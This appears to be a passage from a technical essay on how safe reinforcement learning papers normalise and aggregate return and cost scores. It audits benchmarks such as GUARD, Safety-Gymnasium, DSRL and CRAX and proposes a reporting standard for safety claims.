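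Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *GUARD*, tested TRPO and seven safe methods built on it, using a suite of 72 robot tasks. They divided each score by TRPO's:

$$\text{return score} = \min\left(\frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{TRPO}}},\; 1\right), \qquad \text{cost score} = \frac{J_c}{J_c^{\text{TRPO}}}$$

They treated the cost rate in the same way as the cost.

A reader can't tell from this cost score whether a method meets a limit. A score of 0.3 means that the method's cost was 70 per cent lower than TRPO's. If TRPO's cost was 200, the method's cost was 60, more than twice the usual limit of 25. If TRPO's cost was 50, the method's cost was 15, which is within the limit.

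Zhao and colleagues could not divide by the limit because they set it to zero for every method. Any score above 0 is therefore a violation, and the ratio measures how much harm a method avoided compared with an agent that ignored safety. This is useful to know about a single task.

Comparing tasks is more of a problem. Zhao and colleagues compared a task with eight stationary hazards to one with eight "ghosts", which move towards the robot. TRPO's raw cost was much higher with ghosts. They concluded from the normalised scores that most of the safe methods learned safer policies on the harder task.

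A method can have a lower cost relative to TRPO's on one task than on another without doing less harm there. For the same reason, CPO's lower violation on Safety Gym's level 2 tasks didn't show that it did less harm on them. If TRPO's cost rises from 50 to 200 when the hazards start moving, and another method's rises from 30 to 80, the method's score (its cost divided by TRPO's) falls from 0.6 to 0.4, although it does more than twice as much harm.

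Capping the return score at 1 prevents a weak TRPO run from producing normalised returns of 3 or 5, but it also gives the same score to a method that slightly beats TRPO and one that earns twice TRPO's return.

### Safety-Gymnasium: cost relative to the limit

Ji and colleagues divide return by PPO's return, as in Safety Gym, but divide cost by the limit:

$$\text{return score} = \frac{J_r}{J_r^{\text{PPO}}}, \qquad \text{cost score} = \frac{J_c}{d}$$

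Dividing by the cost limit is the clearest of the four conventions for cost. A score above 1 means that the method exceeded the limit, and the denominator doesn't depend on any trained agent's behaviour. The main drawback is that this doesn't work when the limit is zero.

When comparing their own code library, SafePO, with older ones, Ji and colleagues also reported a single figure, the average return score over ten tasks divided by the average cost score. This figure is much less useful. The table shows it for two implementations of TRPO-Lagrangian:

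| Library | Average return score | Average cost score | Return ÷ cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafePO | 0.52 | 1.02 | 0.51 | 5 of 10 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 8 of 10 |

SafePO's version has the better ratio, even though it broke the limit on half the tasks and the other version did so on two. This ratio lets a high return compensate for a violation, which Ray and colleagues' ranking rules don't allow.

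The ratio can also be high for an agent that does almost nothing. An agent with a return score of 0.05 and a cost score of 0.01 would have a ratio of 5, about ten times that of either implementation. The ratio is undefined on any task where an agent scores 0 on both, as PID-Lagrangian did on DoggoGoal1.

### DSRL: a fixed scale and three limits

In DSRL, the offline suite, Liu and colleagues rescale return between the lowest and highest values observed for the task, $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, and divide cost by the limit:

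$$\text{return score} = \frac{J_r - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad \text{cost score} = \frac{J_c + \epsilon}{d + \epsilon}$$

The small positive number ε allows for a limit of zero. (Their formula also multiplies the return score by 100, but their tables don't.)

The two ends of the return scale stay fixed for each task, even when researchers remove some of the recordings to make learning harder, so later papers can add new methods without changing the old scores. Researchers still used this scoring in 2025, and some copied baseline results from the original paper.

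Normalised returns can fall below 0 or rise above 1. On the Ant speed-limit task, two methods scored −1.01, far below the worst return observed. On the HalfCheetah speed-limit task, one method scored 1.05 with a cost 18 times the limit. The recordings include unsafe episodes, so the highest observed return may exceed what any safe policy can achieve. A return score of 0.7 might therefore be close to the best a safe method can do.

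Liu and colleagues average the scores over three limits: 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks, and 10, 20 and 40 for the rest. They wanted to reward methods that adapt to different safety requirements, and compared this averaging to summary measures such as the area under a curve.

The average can conceal a violation. A policy with a cost of 15 scores 1.5 at a limit of 10, 0.75 at 20 and 0.375 at 40. Its average is

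$$\frac{1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375}{3} = 0.875$$

so it counts as safe, although its cost is 50 per cent above the tightest limit. In general, a policy that behaves the same way at all three limits passes if its cost $C$ satisfies

$$\frac{C}{3}\left(\frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{20} + \frac{1}{40}\right) < 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad C < 17.1$$

For such a policy, testing at three limits amounts to testing at a single limit of 17.1, or 34.3 for the Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

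*Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method that doesn't use the cost limit, and scores it as DSRL does for consistency with earlier work. The main version of the method scored below 1 on all 28 tasks. A policy whose cost exactly equals the tightest limit would score 0.58, and this one scored 0.60 on DroneCircle and 0.62 on CarPush2, so its costs were probably about 10.3 against a limit of 10 and 21.3 against a limit of 20. These excesses are small enough to be chance, but the published average doesn't show them.

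Training a separate policy for each limit doesn't solve the problem. Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, reported that their method met the safety constraints on 35 of 38 tasks, based on these averages. One of the 35 is a driving task called easysparse, with an average cost score of 0.70. An appendix gives its scores as 0.26 at a limit of 10, 1.08 at 20 and 0.81 at 40. The method exceeded the limit of 20, so checking only the tightest limit would also have missed the violation.

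Readers can find the violation because Su and colleagues published these separate scores. Su and colleagues also compared their method with a rival on several tasks, using one strict limit per task. On BallCircle, their method had a cost score of 0.98 at a limit of 5, so it only just met the limit. Every paper that uses DSRL could print the three scores separately, or at least state how many of the limits each method met.

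### Weak references

In principle, an unconstrained agent can earn at least as much as a constrained one, because it can choose any policy that the constrained agent can. If a constrained method has a return score well above 1, the reference agent probably failed to learn the task properly.

Ji and colleagues report several such scores. On PointPush1, RCPO, another Lagrangian method, earned 5.30 times as much reward as PPO while staying within the cost limit. On PointCircle1 and CarCircle1, five of the eight constrained methods scored between 1.33 and 1.72.

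One weak reference can reverse a ranking. The next table averages return scores over Ji and colleagues' 20 navigation tasks, with and without PointPush1:

| Method | All 20 tasks | Without PointPush1 |
|---|---|---|
| RCPO | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.64 | 0.63 |

RCPO's lead comes entirely from PointPush1. RCPO may be better at pushing boxes, but the size of its lead depends on how badly PPO did on that task. If PPO had earned three times as much there, RCPO would have scored 1.77 on the task and averaged about 0.61 overall, while TRPO-Lagrangian would have averaged about 0.62.

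The choice of reference can also change where safety appears to reduce return the most. In Safety Gym, CPO had a return score of 1.005 on tasks with Point, the easy robot, and 0.552 on tasks with Doggo, the hard one. It seemed to lose no return with Point and almost half with Doggo. But TRPO, which, like the original reference, ignores cost, scored 1.436 and 0.688. Dividing CPO's averages by TRPO's gives about 0.70 for Point and 0.80 for Doggo, so CPO now seems to lose more with Point. These ratios of averages are only approximate, but the difference is large.

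**Short training.** Suppose PPO has a return of 10 after 1 million steps and 25 after 10 million. A safe method with a return of 15 scores 1.5 when normalised by the first return and 0.6 when normalised by the second. Authors who train their own method for 10 million steps but take the reference from a shorter run would greatly overstate how much of PPO's return their method keeps.

When PPO's training is unstable, a method's normalised score depends on which PPO runs are used as the reference. Suppose three runs end with returns of 10, 20 and 30. A method with a return of 18 scores 0.9 against their mean, but 1.8 against the worst run and 0.6 against the best. Ray and colleagues averaged PPO's return and cost over the last five batches of training, which reduces noise from variation between episodes, but they still had only three runs per task. Adding seeds for the other methods doesn't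 reduce the error in the reference, which all of their scores share.

Researchers can end up with a weak reference by reusing someone else's poor implementation. Liu and colleagues warn that the version of CPO used in Safety Gym performed below its potential, and that many papers reported poor results because they adopted such code. Any score divided by one of those results would be too high.

The error runs in the opposite direction for cost, because a reference agent with unusually high cost makes every method's cost look small. This is another reason to divide cost by the limit.

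### Negative and near-zero references

Ray and colleagues' formulas assume all reference values are positive. But returns can be negative, and dividing by a negative reference reverses the ranking of the methods.

The RacecarPush1 task shows what can happen. Ji and colleagues' return scores there are relative to PPO, which had a positive return. The last column divides them by PPO-Lagrangian's score instead, as an author might do to show improvement over a standard safe method:

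| Method | Relative to PPO | Relative to PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.94 | −2.35 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | −0.40 | 1.00 |
| PID-Lagrangian | −0.84 | 2.10 |

CPO earned the most of the three, and PID-Lagrangian the least, but the new reference puts PID-Lagrangian first and CPO last.

A reference return just above zero keeps the methods in the same order but exaggerates the differences between them. If the reference agent has a return of 0.1, methods with returns of 1 and 2 score 10 and 20. When this task is averaged with nine ordinary ones, that gap alone would put the second method ahead by a full point.

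Rescaling between two fixed values, as in DSRL, works with negative returns if the two values are far enough apart. Authors who prefer ratios should report the raw return on any task where the reference is negative or close to zero, and leave that task out of every method's average.

### Scales set by the other methods

Some authors give the best method in their paper a score of 1 on each task and the worst a score of 0. This needs no separate reference agent, but each score then depends on which other methods the authors included. Suppose they compare A, B and C on two tasks, then add a fourth method, D:

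| Method | Return, task 1 | Return, task 2 | Average score without D | Average score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| B | 16 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| C | 10 | 25 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| D | −30 | 30 | – | 0.13 |

Without D, A leads B. Including D shrinks the gap between A and B on task 1 from 0.40 to 0.08, because D does so badly on that task, but leaves their gap on task 2 the same. This puts B ahead, although neither A nor B has changed. An author could produce either ranking by including or omitting a poor baseline.

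GUARD has a milder form of this problem. When an experiment contains negative returns, Zhao and colleagues shift all the returns upwards by an amount based on the lowest one, then divide them by TRPO's shifted return. Suppose TRPO has a return of 20, a second method has 10 and the worst method has −5. If the shift brings the worst method to zero, the second method scores 15 ÷ 25, or 0.6. If the worst return were −30 instead, the second method would score 40 ÷ 50, or 0.8.

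### What to publish

Normalised scores are still useful for summarising many tasks. Authors can prevent most of the problems above by publishing a little more information:

1. Print raw return and cost beside the normalised scores, at least in an appendix. Readers can then recalculate the scores with a different reference.
2. Publish the reference values for each task, along with the reference agent's training length, number of seeds and source code.
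3. Check the reference against the other methods. If a constrained method clearly earns more, train the reference agent for longer, tune it or use a stronger one.
4. Always show cost against the limit, separately for each limit. If the limit is zero, give the raw cost.
5. Fix both ends of any rescaled range before comparing methods, and keep them the same when adding new ones.

For TRPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1, the result could look like this:

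| Return | PPO's return | Return score | Cost | Limit | Cost ÷ limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.99 | 26.32 | 0.72 | 22.87 | 25 | 0.91 |

A note under the table would give PPO's training length as 10 million steps. A reader who thinks PPO should have reached a return of 30 can then calculate that the return score would fall to 0.63, while the cost score would stay at 0.91.

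## Combining tasks and stating an honest safety claim

Once costs are on a common scale, authors can average them over tasks. Suppose a method's cost is 0.2 times the limit on four tasks and 3.0 times the limit on a fifth. The average is

$$\frac{4 \times 0.2 + 3.0}{5} = 0.76$$

This looks like a comfortable pass, although the method causes three times the permitted harm on one task. *SteinGate* describes the same problem within a single task, where many safe episodes can offset a rare catastrophe. Offsetting is even harder to justify between tasks, because causing little harm in one task doesn't help anyone hurt in another.

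### Ways to combine tasks

Authors have several alternatives to the average. The table applies each of them to the same five tasks.

| Rule | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Average ratio of cost to limit | 0.76 | Violations that low costs elsewhere cancel out |
| Number of tasks within the limit | 4 of 5 | How large the violation is |
| Mean excess, as a share of the limit | 0.4 | Whether the excess comes from one task or many |
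| Worst task | 3.0 | The other four tasks |
| Average return on the safe tasks only | Return on four tasks | Everything about the fifth task |
| Return and cost for each task | Five pairs | Nothing, but it gives no overall ranking |

The mean excess counts a task within the limit as zero, so low costs on some tasks can't cancel violations on others. The result on the worst task is the strictest measure, but it tends to get worse with more tasks, because a method tested on 20 tasks has more chances to fail badly than one tested on five. The comparison is therefore fair only if both methods are tested on the same tasks.

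Some authors combine return and safety into one score. *SB-TRPO* uses "safe reward", the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. On level 2 of Point Goal, FOCOPS had a safe reward of 2.2 and the paper's new method had 1.6, but only 34 per cent of FOCOPS's episodes had no violation, compared with 68 per cent for the new method. FOCOPS scored higher because the high return in its safe episodes made up for its many unsafe ones.

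Safe reward also counts unsafe episodes as zero when returns are negative, so violations can raise a method's score. On the same task, CPO had an ordinary return of −1.5 but a safe reward of −1.3, because some of its episodes with negative returns also had violations. *SB-TRPO* limits these problems by printing the share of safe episodes next to the score, and by marking a safe reward as the best only if at least half of the method's episodes were safe. Its lower table gives the raw returns and costs.

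### CRAX's summary table

Tomilin and colleagues summarise each method's CRAX results with two numbers. The first is the share of the 24 task levels (eight tasks at three levels) on which the method was safe, meaning its cost was below 25. The second is the number of task levels it won, meaning it had the highest return among the safe methods. PPO-Lagrangian was safe on 96 per cent of the task levels and won 2, while P3O was safe on 71 per cent and won 8.

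They also print the return and cost behind every entry, so readers can apply other rules to the same results. In the next table, the return score is a method's return divided by the best return any safe method achieved on that task level. It leaves out level 3 of Spider Lift, which no safe method learned.

| Method | Within limit (of 24) | Wins | Mean cost | Mean excess | Highest cost | Return score, safe levels only | Return score, unsafe levels as 0 |
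|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3 | 2 | 225.6 | 201.3 | 1,244.7 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 | 16.2 | 0.01 | 25.3 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 19 | 1 | 16.7 | 0.17 | 26.5 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 | 19.0 | 0.57 | 29.0 | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 | 15.0 | 0.39 | 32.5 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| CRPO | 14 | 3 | 18.3 | 1.00 | 36.3 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Four of these six methods come first under at least one rule:

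- PPO-Lagrangian is within the limit most often, and has the lowest mean excess and the lowest highest cost.
- P3O has the most wins.
- FOCOPS has the lowest mean cost, partly because it barely moves on several of the walking tasks.
- Plain PPO has the best return score on safe levels only. It was safe on just three levels, where it did well, and the rule ignores the other 21.

The last rule is therefore useless as a safety measure. Counting unsafe levels as zero fixes this and puts PPO-Lagrangian slightly ahead of P3O. The order reverses when level 3 of Spider Lift is included, with P3O leading by 0.58 to 0.55.

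P3O also does better than PPO-Lagrangian in a direct comparison where a safe method beats an unsafe one and the higher return decides between two safe methods. P3O wins on 14 task levels and loses on nine, and neither wins on the one where both exceeded the limit. P3O loses six of those nine because it exceeded the limit.

Tomilin and colleagues call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest baselines. That is reasonable if the limit of 25 is a convention, since P3O never exceeded it by more than 4. PPO-Lagrangian is the better choice if the limit is a real safety requirement, because it went over only once, by 0.3.

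The last column of the summary table, "Total", gives the sum of each method's wins and the average of its safety percentages. Its best feature is that it keeps the two figures separate, since adding 8 wins to 71 per cent would produce a meaningless number. Readers can see that P3O wins more often and PPO-Lagrangian is safe more often, then decide which matters more to them.

Neither figure shows how far a cost is from the limit. In the safety percentage, PPO-Lagrangian's cost of 25.3 on Point Circle and PPO's cost of 1,244.7 on Humanoid Velocity both count as unsafe. Wins can depend on tiny differences in cost. On level 1 of Point Goal, FOCOPS had the higher return, 37.2, but its cost was 25.1, so the win went to PPO-Lagrangian, with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. On level 3 of Reacher Reach, CRPO had a higher return than FOCOPS, but its cost, printed as 25.0, counted as unsafe, so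 FOCOPS won. If a cost of 25.0 had counted as safe, FOCOPS would have five wins in total and CRPO four.

A win also isn't necessarily evidence of safe learning, since both of plain PPO's wins came on task levels where even an agent that ignores cost stays within the limit.

### The interquartile mean

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends a different average, the interquartile mean (IQM). Researchers pool the normalised scores of all runs on all tasks, drop the lowest and highest quarters, and average the rest.

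Agarwal and colleagues had good reasons for preferring the IQM, though they were writing about reward. A few tasks can dominate the ordinary mean. On Atari games, for example, with scores scaled so that an average human gets 1, two algorithms scored above 50 on James Bond. The median avoids this problem, but an algorithm could score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing it. The median is also imprecise. When Agarwal and colleagues artificially raised one algorithm's scores on 26 Atari games, they needed about 25 runs per game to detect a 25 per cent improvement with the median and about 100 to detect a 10 per cent improvement, while the IQM needed fewer runs.

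The IQM suits cost much less well. With reward, the highest quarter contains exceptional successes, and dropping them makes a method look less impressive. With cost, the highest quarter contains the worst failures, so dropping them makes a method look safer. Suppose six runs have a cost of 5 and two have a cost of 95. The mean is

$$\frac{6 \times 5 + 2 \times 95}{8} = 27.5$$

which is over a limit of 25. The IQM drops two of the runs with a cost of 5 and both of the runs with a cost of 95, leaving an average of 5.

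Pooling over tasks makes this worse. With eight tasks and ten runs per task, the IQM drops the 20 highest costs out of 80. A method could exceed the limit tenfold in every run of two tasks, and the IQM would be the same as if those 20 costs were only slightly higher than the rest.

The CRAX results for PPO-Cost, which simply subtracts cost from reward, show how the IQM can hide a high cost on one task. The method's average cost over the eight level 1 tasks was 29.9, mostly because its cost on Point Push was 150.8, six times the permitted amount. The IQM of the same eight task averages is 14.2.

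The same problem occurs outside safety research. *SUN* (2026), a paper on exploration, compares several versions of its method on tasks that include simulated mazes. One version ranked second by IQM but fifth by median coverage, because it collapsed on some seeds of the two hardest mazes and the IQM excluded those seeds.

#### The case for using it on cost

Recent safe RL papers apply the interquartile mean (IQM) to safety. Milosevic and colleagues plot the IQM of return and cost over eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks and all seeds. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports the share of safe episodes as an IQM over seeds.

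There are three arguments for summarising cost with the interquartile mean (IQM). A single failed run can dominate a mean over five seeds, so the IQM gives a steadier estimate of typical performance. It also lets researchers summarise return and cost in the same way. And if developers train several policies in a simulator, test them and discard the bad ones, a typical run may matter more to them than the worst.

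The IQM can even be stricter than the mean. Suppose two runs have a cost of 0, because the robot never moved, and six have a cost of 30. The mean is 22.5, which is within the limit, but the IQM is 30, which correctly shows that most runs were unsafe.

These are reasons to report the IQM as an additional figure, but not to use it to decide whether a method is safe, because that depends largely on the runs it drops. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* handles this well by reporting both the typical run and the failures. For CPO on the drone task, it gives an IQM of 83.3 per cent safe episodes, but also reports that 70.0 per cent of all episodes were safe and that the worst violation was 2.41 metres above the height limit.

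Milosevic and colleagues' pooled figure is harder to use alone because it can't show that neither of their methods met the cost limit on PointGoal at 1 million steps. They conclude from the figure that one of these methods has the best overall trade-off between return and violations. They report the missed limit in the text, where they first check each method against the limit, then compare returns among those that meet it.

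Two of Agarwal and colleagues' other tools suit cost better. The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. The equivalent for cost is the mean excess over the limit. A performance profile plots the share of runs that score above each possible value. For cost, it would show the share of runs that exceeded the limit, twice the limit, four times the limit and so on, without dropping any runs.

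### A standard for aggregate safety claims

No single average is enough to support a claim that a method is safe across many tasks. The following nine items together would be.

1. **Fix the safety measure and the limit before training.** Authors who choose them afterwards can pick the combination that favours their method. They should also state whether a cost equal to the limit passes, as CRPO's result on Reacher Reach shows. The limit itself matters a great deal. When *SB-TRPO* raised its baselines' limit from 0 to 15, they became less safe on the easier tasks without earning much more reward.

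2. **Account for every task.** Give a result or a reason for each task in the suite, and count failures to run or to learn as failures. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a method was safe on every task that the authors tried or only on those they printed.

3. **Use the same settings for all tasks, or disclose the tuning.** If the settings change from task to task, the claim is about a method plus someone who tunes it.

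4. **Match the training budgets.** On PointGoal, one of Milosevic and colleagues' methods was over the limit after 1 million steps. After 3 million, it had a return of 18.1 and a cost of 23.3. They didn't train the baselines for 3 million steps, so the longer result shows that the method can improve but not that it beats them.

5. **Do enough runs, and give an interval for each task.** The interval should come from differences between training runs, not just between episodes. With three runs of each method, a comparison can be very weak even when the results look clear. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* compares groups of three runs with a permutation test, which asks how often random relabelling of the runs would produce an equally large difference. There are only 20 ways to split six runs into two groups of three, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05.

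6. **Publish the raw return and cost of every run, along with any reference scores.** Readers can then apply their own rules. The comparison of six CRAX methods above was possible only because Tomilin and colleagues printed raw averages. With the individual runs, a reader could also calculate intervals and count unsafe runs. Agarwal and colleagues released all of theirs for this reason.

7. **Count the tasks on which the upper confidence bound is below the limit.** An average of 24.9 is weak evidence that the true cost is below 25. To count, a task must also meet the preset minimum return.

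8. **Report the worst task and the tail.** The count in item 7 doesn't show how bad the failures are. Authors should name the task with the highest cost relative to its limit, and give its mean cost and tail cost. Tetteh and Fleming call a policy "tail-safe" only if its tail cost is within the limit. Another option is to report two rates, as *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* does. It counts an episode as a violation if its cost exceeds the limit, and as a catastrophe if its cost exceeds four times the limit.

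9. **Report violations during training.** On real hardware, each one can do damage. *SafeExplorer* therefore counts a robot's falls during training. In its simulations, its method had 255 times fewer falls than PPO on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on a model of the Go1 robot dog.

Item 7 makes the largest difference to published results. Tomilin and colleagues don't print a confidence interval for each cost, but suppose that every interval extended 5 per cent above the mean. A mean cost would then have to be below about 23.8 to pass:

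| Method | Mean below 25 | Upper bound below 25 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 19 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| P3O | 17 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| FOCOPS | 20 of 24 | 12 of 24 |

PPO-Lagrangian's lead over PID-Lagrangian disappears, and FOCOPS falls from second place to last. FOCOPS loses eight task levels because its cost is often between 24 and 25. It may well be safe on all eight, but the results wouldn't show that.

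*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) reports a "pessimistic" cost, the mean plus one standard deviation. This rightly penalises methods with erratic costs. But a standard deviation doesn't shrink as researchers add runs, so it measures the spread of costs rather than the uncertainty in the mean. A confidence bound is a better test of whether the average cost meets the limit.

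Authors who check many tasks will also see some false passes. If a method's true cost were exactly 25 on all 24 task levels, it would pass a one-sided 95 per cent bound on about one level by chance (24 × 0.05 = 1.2). A chance pass hardly matters for a claim that the method is safe on every task, because the method has to pass on all of them. It matters more if the authors pick out one or two tasks as successes.

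For item 9, one training measure may not be enough. When Eckel and colleagues compared five methods on PointCircle1, SAC-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC in the last third of training but the highest cost rate (0.33) over all of training.

### Model claims

An honest claim based on a large study might read as follows. The method and its numbers are invented.

> With the same settings for all tasks and 10 million training steps, method M kept its mean episode cost below 25 on 13 of 16 navigation tasks, judged by the upper 95 per cent confidence bound with 20 runs per task. On its worst task, CarButton2, its mean cost was 41 and its tail cost was 160. Its cost rate during training averaged 0.031 over the 16 tasks.

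The claim gives the number of tasks before the result, so a reader knows that the method didn't meet the standard on three tasks. It doesn't call the method "safe" because the method isn't safe on CarButton2. The raw scores, tuning details and reference values can go in an appendix.

A small study can still make a useful claim, as long as the claim is weaker:

> Method M stayed below the cost limit of 25 in all three runs on each of four tasks, and no run had a cost above 22. Three runs per task are too few to show how often training would produce an unsafe policy.

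The second sentence is necessary because a method that produces an unsafe policy as often as 63 per cent of the time could still give three safe runs out of three. Reports of small studies should also avoid words such as "reliably" and "consistently", which describe what would happen in new runs.

CRAX's published results for PPO-Lagrangian fall between these two examples. They support this claim:

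PPO-Lagrangian used the same settings for all tasks, with 500 million training steps and ten runs per task. Its mean cost was below 25 on 23 of 24 task levels and 25.3 on the other. It had the highest return of any safe method on two levels.

To make the stronger kind of claim, Tomilin and colleagues would need to add a confidence bound for each task level and a tail cost. They tested each policy on 128 episodes, so they probably already have the data to calculate both.

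### Objections

**The standard takes too long to run for most researchers.** CRAX's full evaluation covers eight methods on 24 task levels with ten seeds each, for a total of 1,920 training runs and 960 billion environment steps. Tomilin and colleagues completed it in two weeks on one H100 graphics processor, but they estimate that the equivalent on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year.

But most studies don't need one so large. Comparing four methods on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten runs of 10 million steps for each method on each task, would take 3.2 billion steps. At Safety-Gymnasium's peak speeds of 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, depending on the task, the simulation would take between two and twelve days. Tuning, learning updates and any tasks with legged robots would add to this.

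Fixing the limit in advance, listing the omitted tasks, printing raw scores and naming the worst task also require no extra training. Researchers who can complete only three runs can still follow every other item and make the weaker claim.

Incentives may be the more serious obstacle. Agarwal and colleagues point out that rigorous evaluation generally leads to more cautious claims, so researchers have little reason to adopt it on their own. They suggest that conferences and reviewers could require it. In safe RL, reviewers would also have to stop treating "13 of 16 tasks" as a worse result than an average of 0.76.

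The objection that one standard can't fit such different methods is partly right. Item 9, for example, doesn't apply to offline methods. *SafeExplorer* has no cost limit because it tries to minimise falls, not keep them below a set number. It therefore can't report how many tasks stayed within a limit, but it can report falls per run and the number of successful runs. On the Ant task, its method reached the required return on all ten seeds, while none of the five baselines reached it on any seed.

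A cost limit of 0 needs a different version of item 7, because costs can't be negative and so no upper confidence bound on the mean can be below 0. *SB-TRPO* argues that a positive limit makes no sense where any violation is a catastrophe. Authors who use a limit of 0 should instead report the share of episodes with no violation, along with a lower confidence bound that accounts for differences between runs.

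Authors of methods with a safety proof should state its assumptions and use the experiments to check them.

In all these cases, authors can mark an item "not applicable" and explain why. Following the standard means disclosing the same kinds of facts, which is less demanding than making every method pass the same test.

People choosing a method may want to know which is best, and a single ranking is easier to use for that than a list of nine items. A single ranking also makes it harder for authors to emphasise whichever figure favours them.

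However, the ranking depends on the rule that produced it. Four different methods came first in the CRAX comparison, and Agarwal and colleagues found that the order of well-known algorithms on Atari differed between the median and the IQM. Leaderboard organisers who need an order could rank methods by the count in item 7 and break ties by return. They should publish the rule before anyone submits results and print each method's worst task beside its position.

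A paper can still rank methods on each task, and these rankings are often more useful than a combined total. On Point Push, FOCOPS had the highest return of any safe method at all three levels of CRAX. Someone building a robot to push objects would learn more from that result than from FOCOPS's total of six wins.

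## A worked audit of one published comparison

As, Usmanova and colleagues introduced LAMBDA, a safe RL method, in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (2022). They compared it with standard baselines on SG6, a set of six Safety Gym tasks, and claimed state-of-the-art results for sample efficiency and constraint violation. Their appendices report both raw and normalised scores, so a reader can redo the calculations behind the claim.

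Later methods for the same kind of task include Safe SLAC (2022), SafeDreamer (2023) and CERL (2024), so an audit of LAMBDA can't show which method is best today.

LAMBDA learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes simulated in that model. Because the model may be wrong, LAMBDA draws several versions of it that all fit the data and simulates episodes in each. It then uses the highest predicted return and the highest predicted cost. If five versions predict costs of 12, 18, 20, 22 and 30, LAMBDA uses 30 and treats the policy as unsafe under a limit of 25, although the average prediction is 20.4.

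### The completed form

These are the main entries for the comparison on SG6:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety measure and limit | Mean episode cost, with a limit of 25; cost rate |
| Tasks | 6 of 18, a published slate |
| Settings across tasks | Same |
| Inputs | Camera images for LAMBDA, sensor readings for the baselines |
| Training steps | 1M or 2M, by task |
| Seeds | 5 |
| Evaluation episodes | 10 |
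| Checkpoint | End of training |
| Reference for normalisation | PPO, probably after the same short training |
| Aggregate | Mean over six tasks; a summary figure rescaled between the best and worst methods |

### Tasks, settings and inputs

As and colleagues did not choose which tasks to test, and they reported results for all six. These included PointPush1, where the robot has to push a box to a goal and LAMBDA earned almost no reward. An author who wanted a better average could have left this task out on the grounds that the camera caused the failure.

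The camera may well be the cause. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022) introduced Safe SLAC, which also learns from images and also failed on PointPush1. They explain that the robot can't see its surroundings while it pushes the box. The baselines with sensor readings earned much more reward on this task.

The difference in inputs mostly counts in LAMBDA's favour. Safety Gym's sensors give the robot the direction and distance of each type of object on every side, while the camera shows only what is in front of it, so LAMBDA is working with harder inputs when it beats a baseline. But the comparison can't show how much LAMBDA's method contributes, because none of the baselines learned from images.

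LAMBDA used the same settings for all six tasks, so its results don't depend on tuning by task. The table of settings can't show how many others the researchers tried first. Hogewind and colleagues also started with one configuration, but Safe SLAC exceeded the cost limit on DoggoGoal1. They tripled the multiplier's learning rate for that task and plotted the result separately as Safe SLAC+, so readers can tell the two apart.

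### The average return of 1.526

LAMBDA's average normalised return was 1.526, which seems to mean that it earned about half as much again as PPO. Most of this comes from DoggoGoal1, where it scored 5.400. The six scores add up to 6 × 1.526 = 9.156, so the average without DoggoGoal1 is

$$\frac{9.156 - 5.400}{5} = 0.751$$

CPO averages 0.981 on the same five tasks. Leaving out one task therefore changes LAMBDA's average from about 50% above PPO's to about 25% below it, and also puts it below CPO's.

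On five of the six tasks, LAMBDA had the highest return of any method whose mean cost met the limit, so CPO's higher return doesn't make it the better method. This result is much stronger evidence than the average return because it doesn't depend on how the returns are scaled.

The raw scores show why DoggoGoal1 counts for so much. LAMBDA's raw return there was 5.867, so the PPO reference must have been

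$$\frac{5.867}{5.400} \approx 1.09$$

PPO can earn far more than that on this task. Ray and colleagues trained it for 100 million steps and plotted its return on an axis that runs to 50. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2021) reported a return of 38.76 in *Lyapunov Barrier Policy Optimization*. Ji and colleagues got 43.10 on the successor suite, where returns may differ somewhat.

| Agent on DoggoGoal1 | Return | LAMBDA's return ÷ this return |
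|---|---|---|
| PPO, reference implied by LAMBDA's scores | 1.09 | 5.40 |
| PPO, Sikchi and colleagues | 38.76 | 0.15 |
| PPO, Ji and colleagues | 43.10 | 0.14 |
| CPO, Ji and colleagues | 12.73 | 0.46 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Ji and colleagues | 7.88 | 0.74 |

The most likely explanation is that As and colleagues took the reference from PPO after the same short training as the other methods, when the four-legged robot could barely walk. This is an inference from the size of the number.

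There is a case for such a reference. If every method gets the same number of steps, it is natural to give PPO that number as well, and the choice can't change the order of the methods on DoggoGoal1. But it changes the average a great deal. Dividing by 1.09 instead of 38.76 gives DoggoGoal1 about 36 times as much weight. With 38.76 as the reference, LAMBDA would score 0.151 on the task, and its average over all six would be

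$$\frac{3.756 + 0.151}{6} = 0.651$$

This calculation replaces only one of the six references. PPO would probably have earned more on the other five tasks with longer training too, which would lower LAMBDA's average further.

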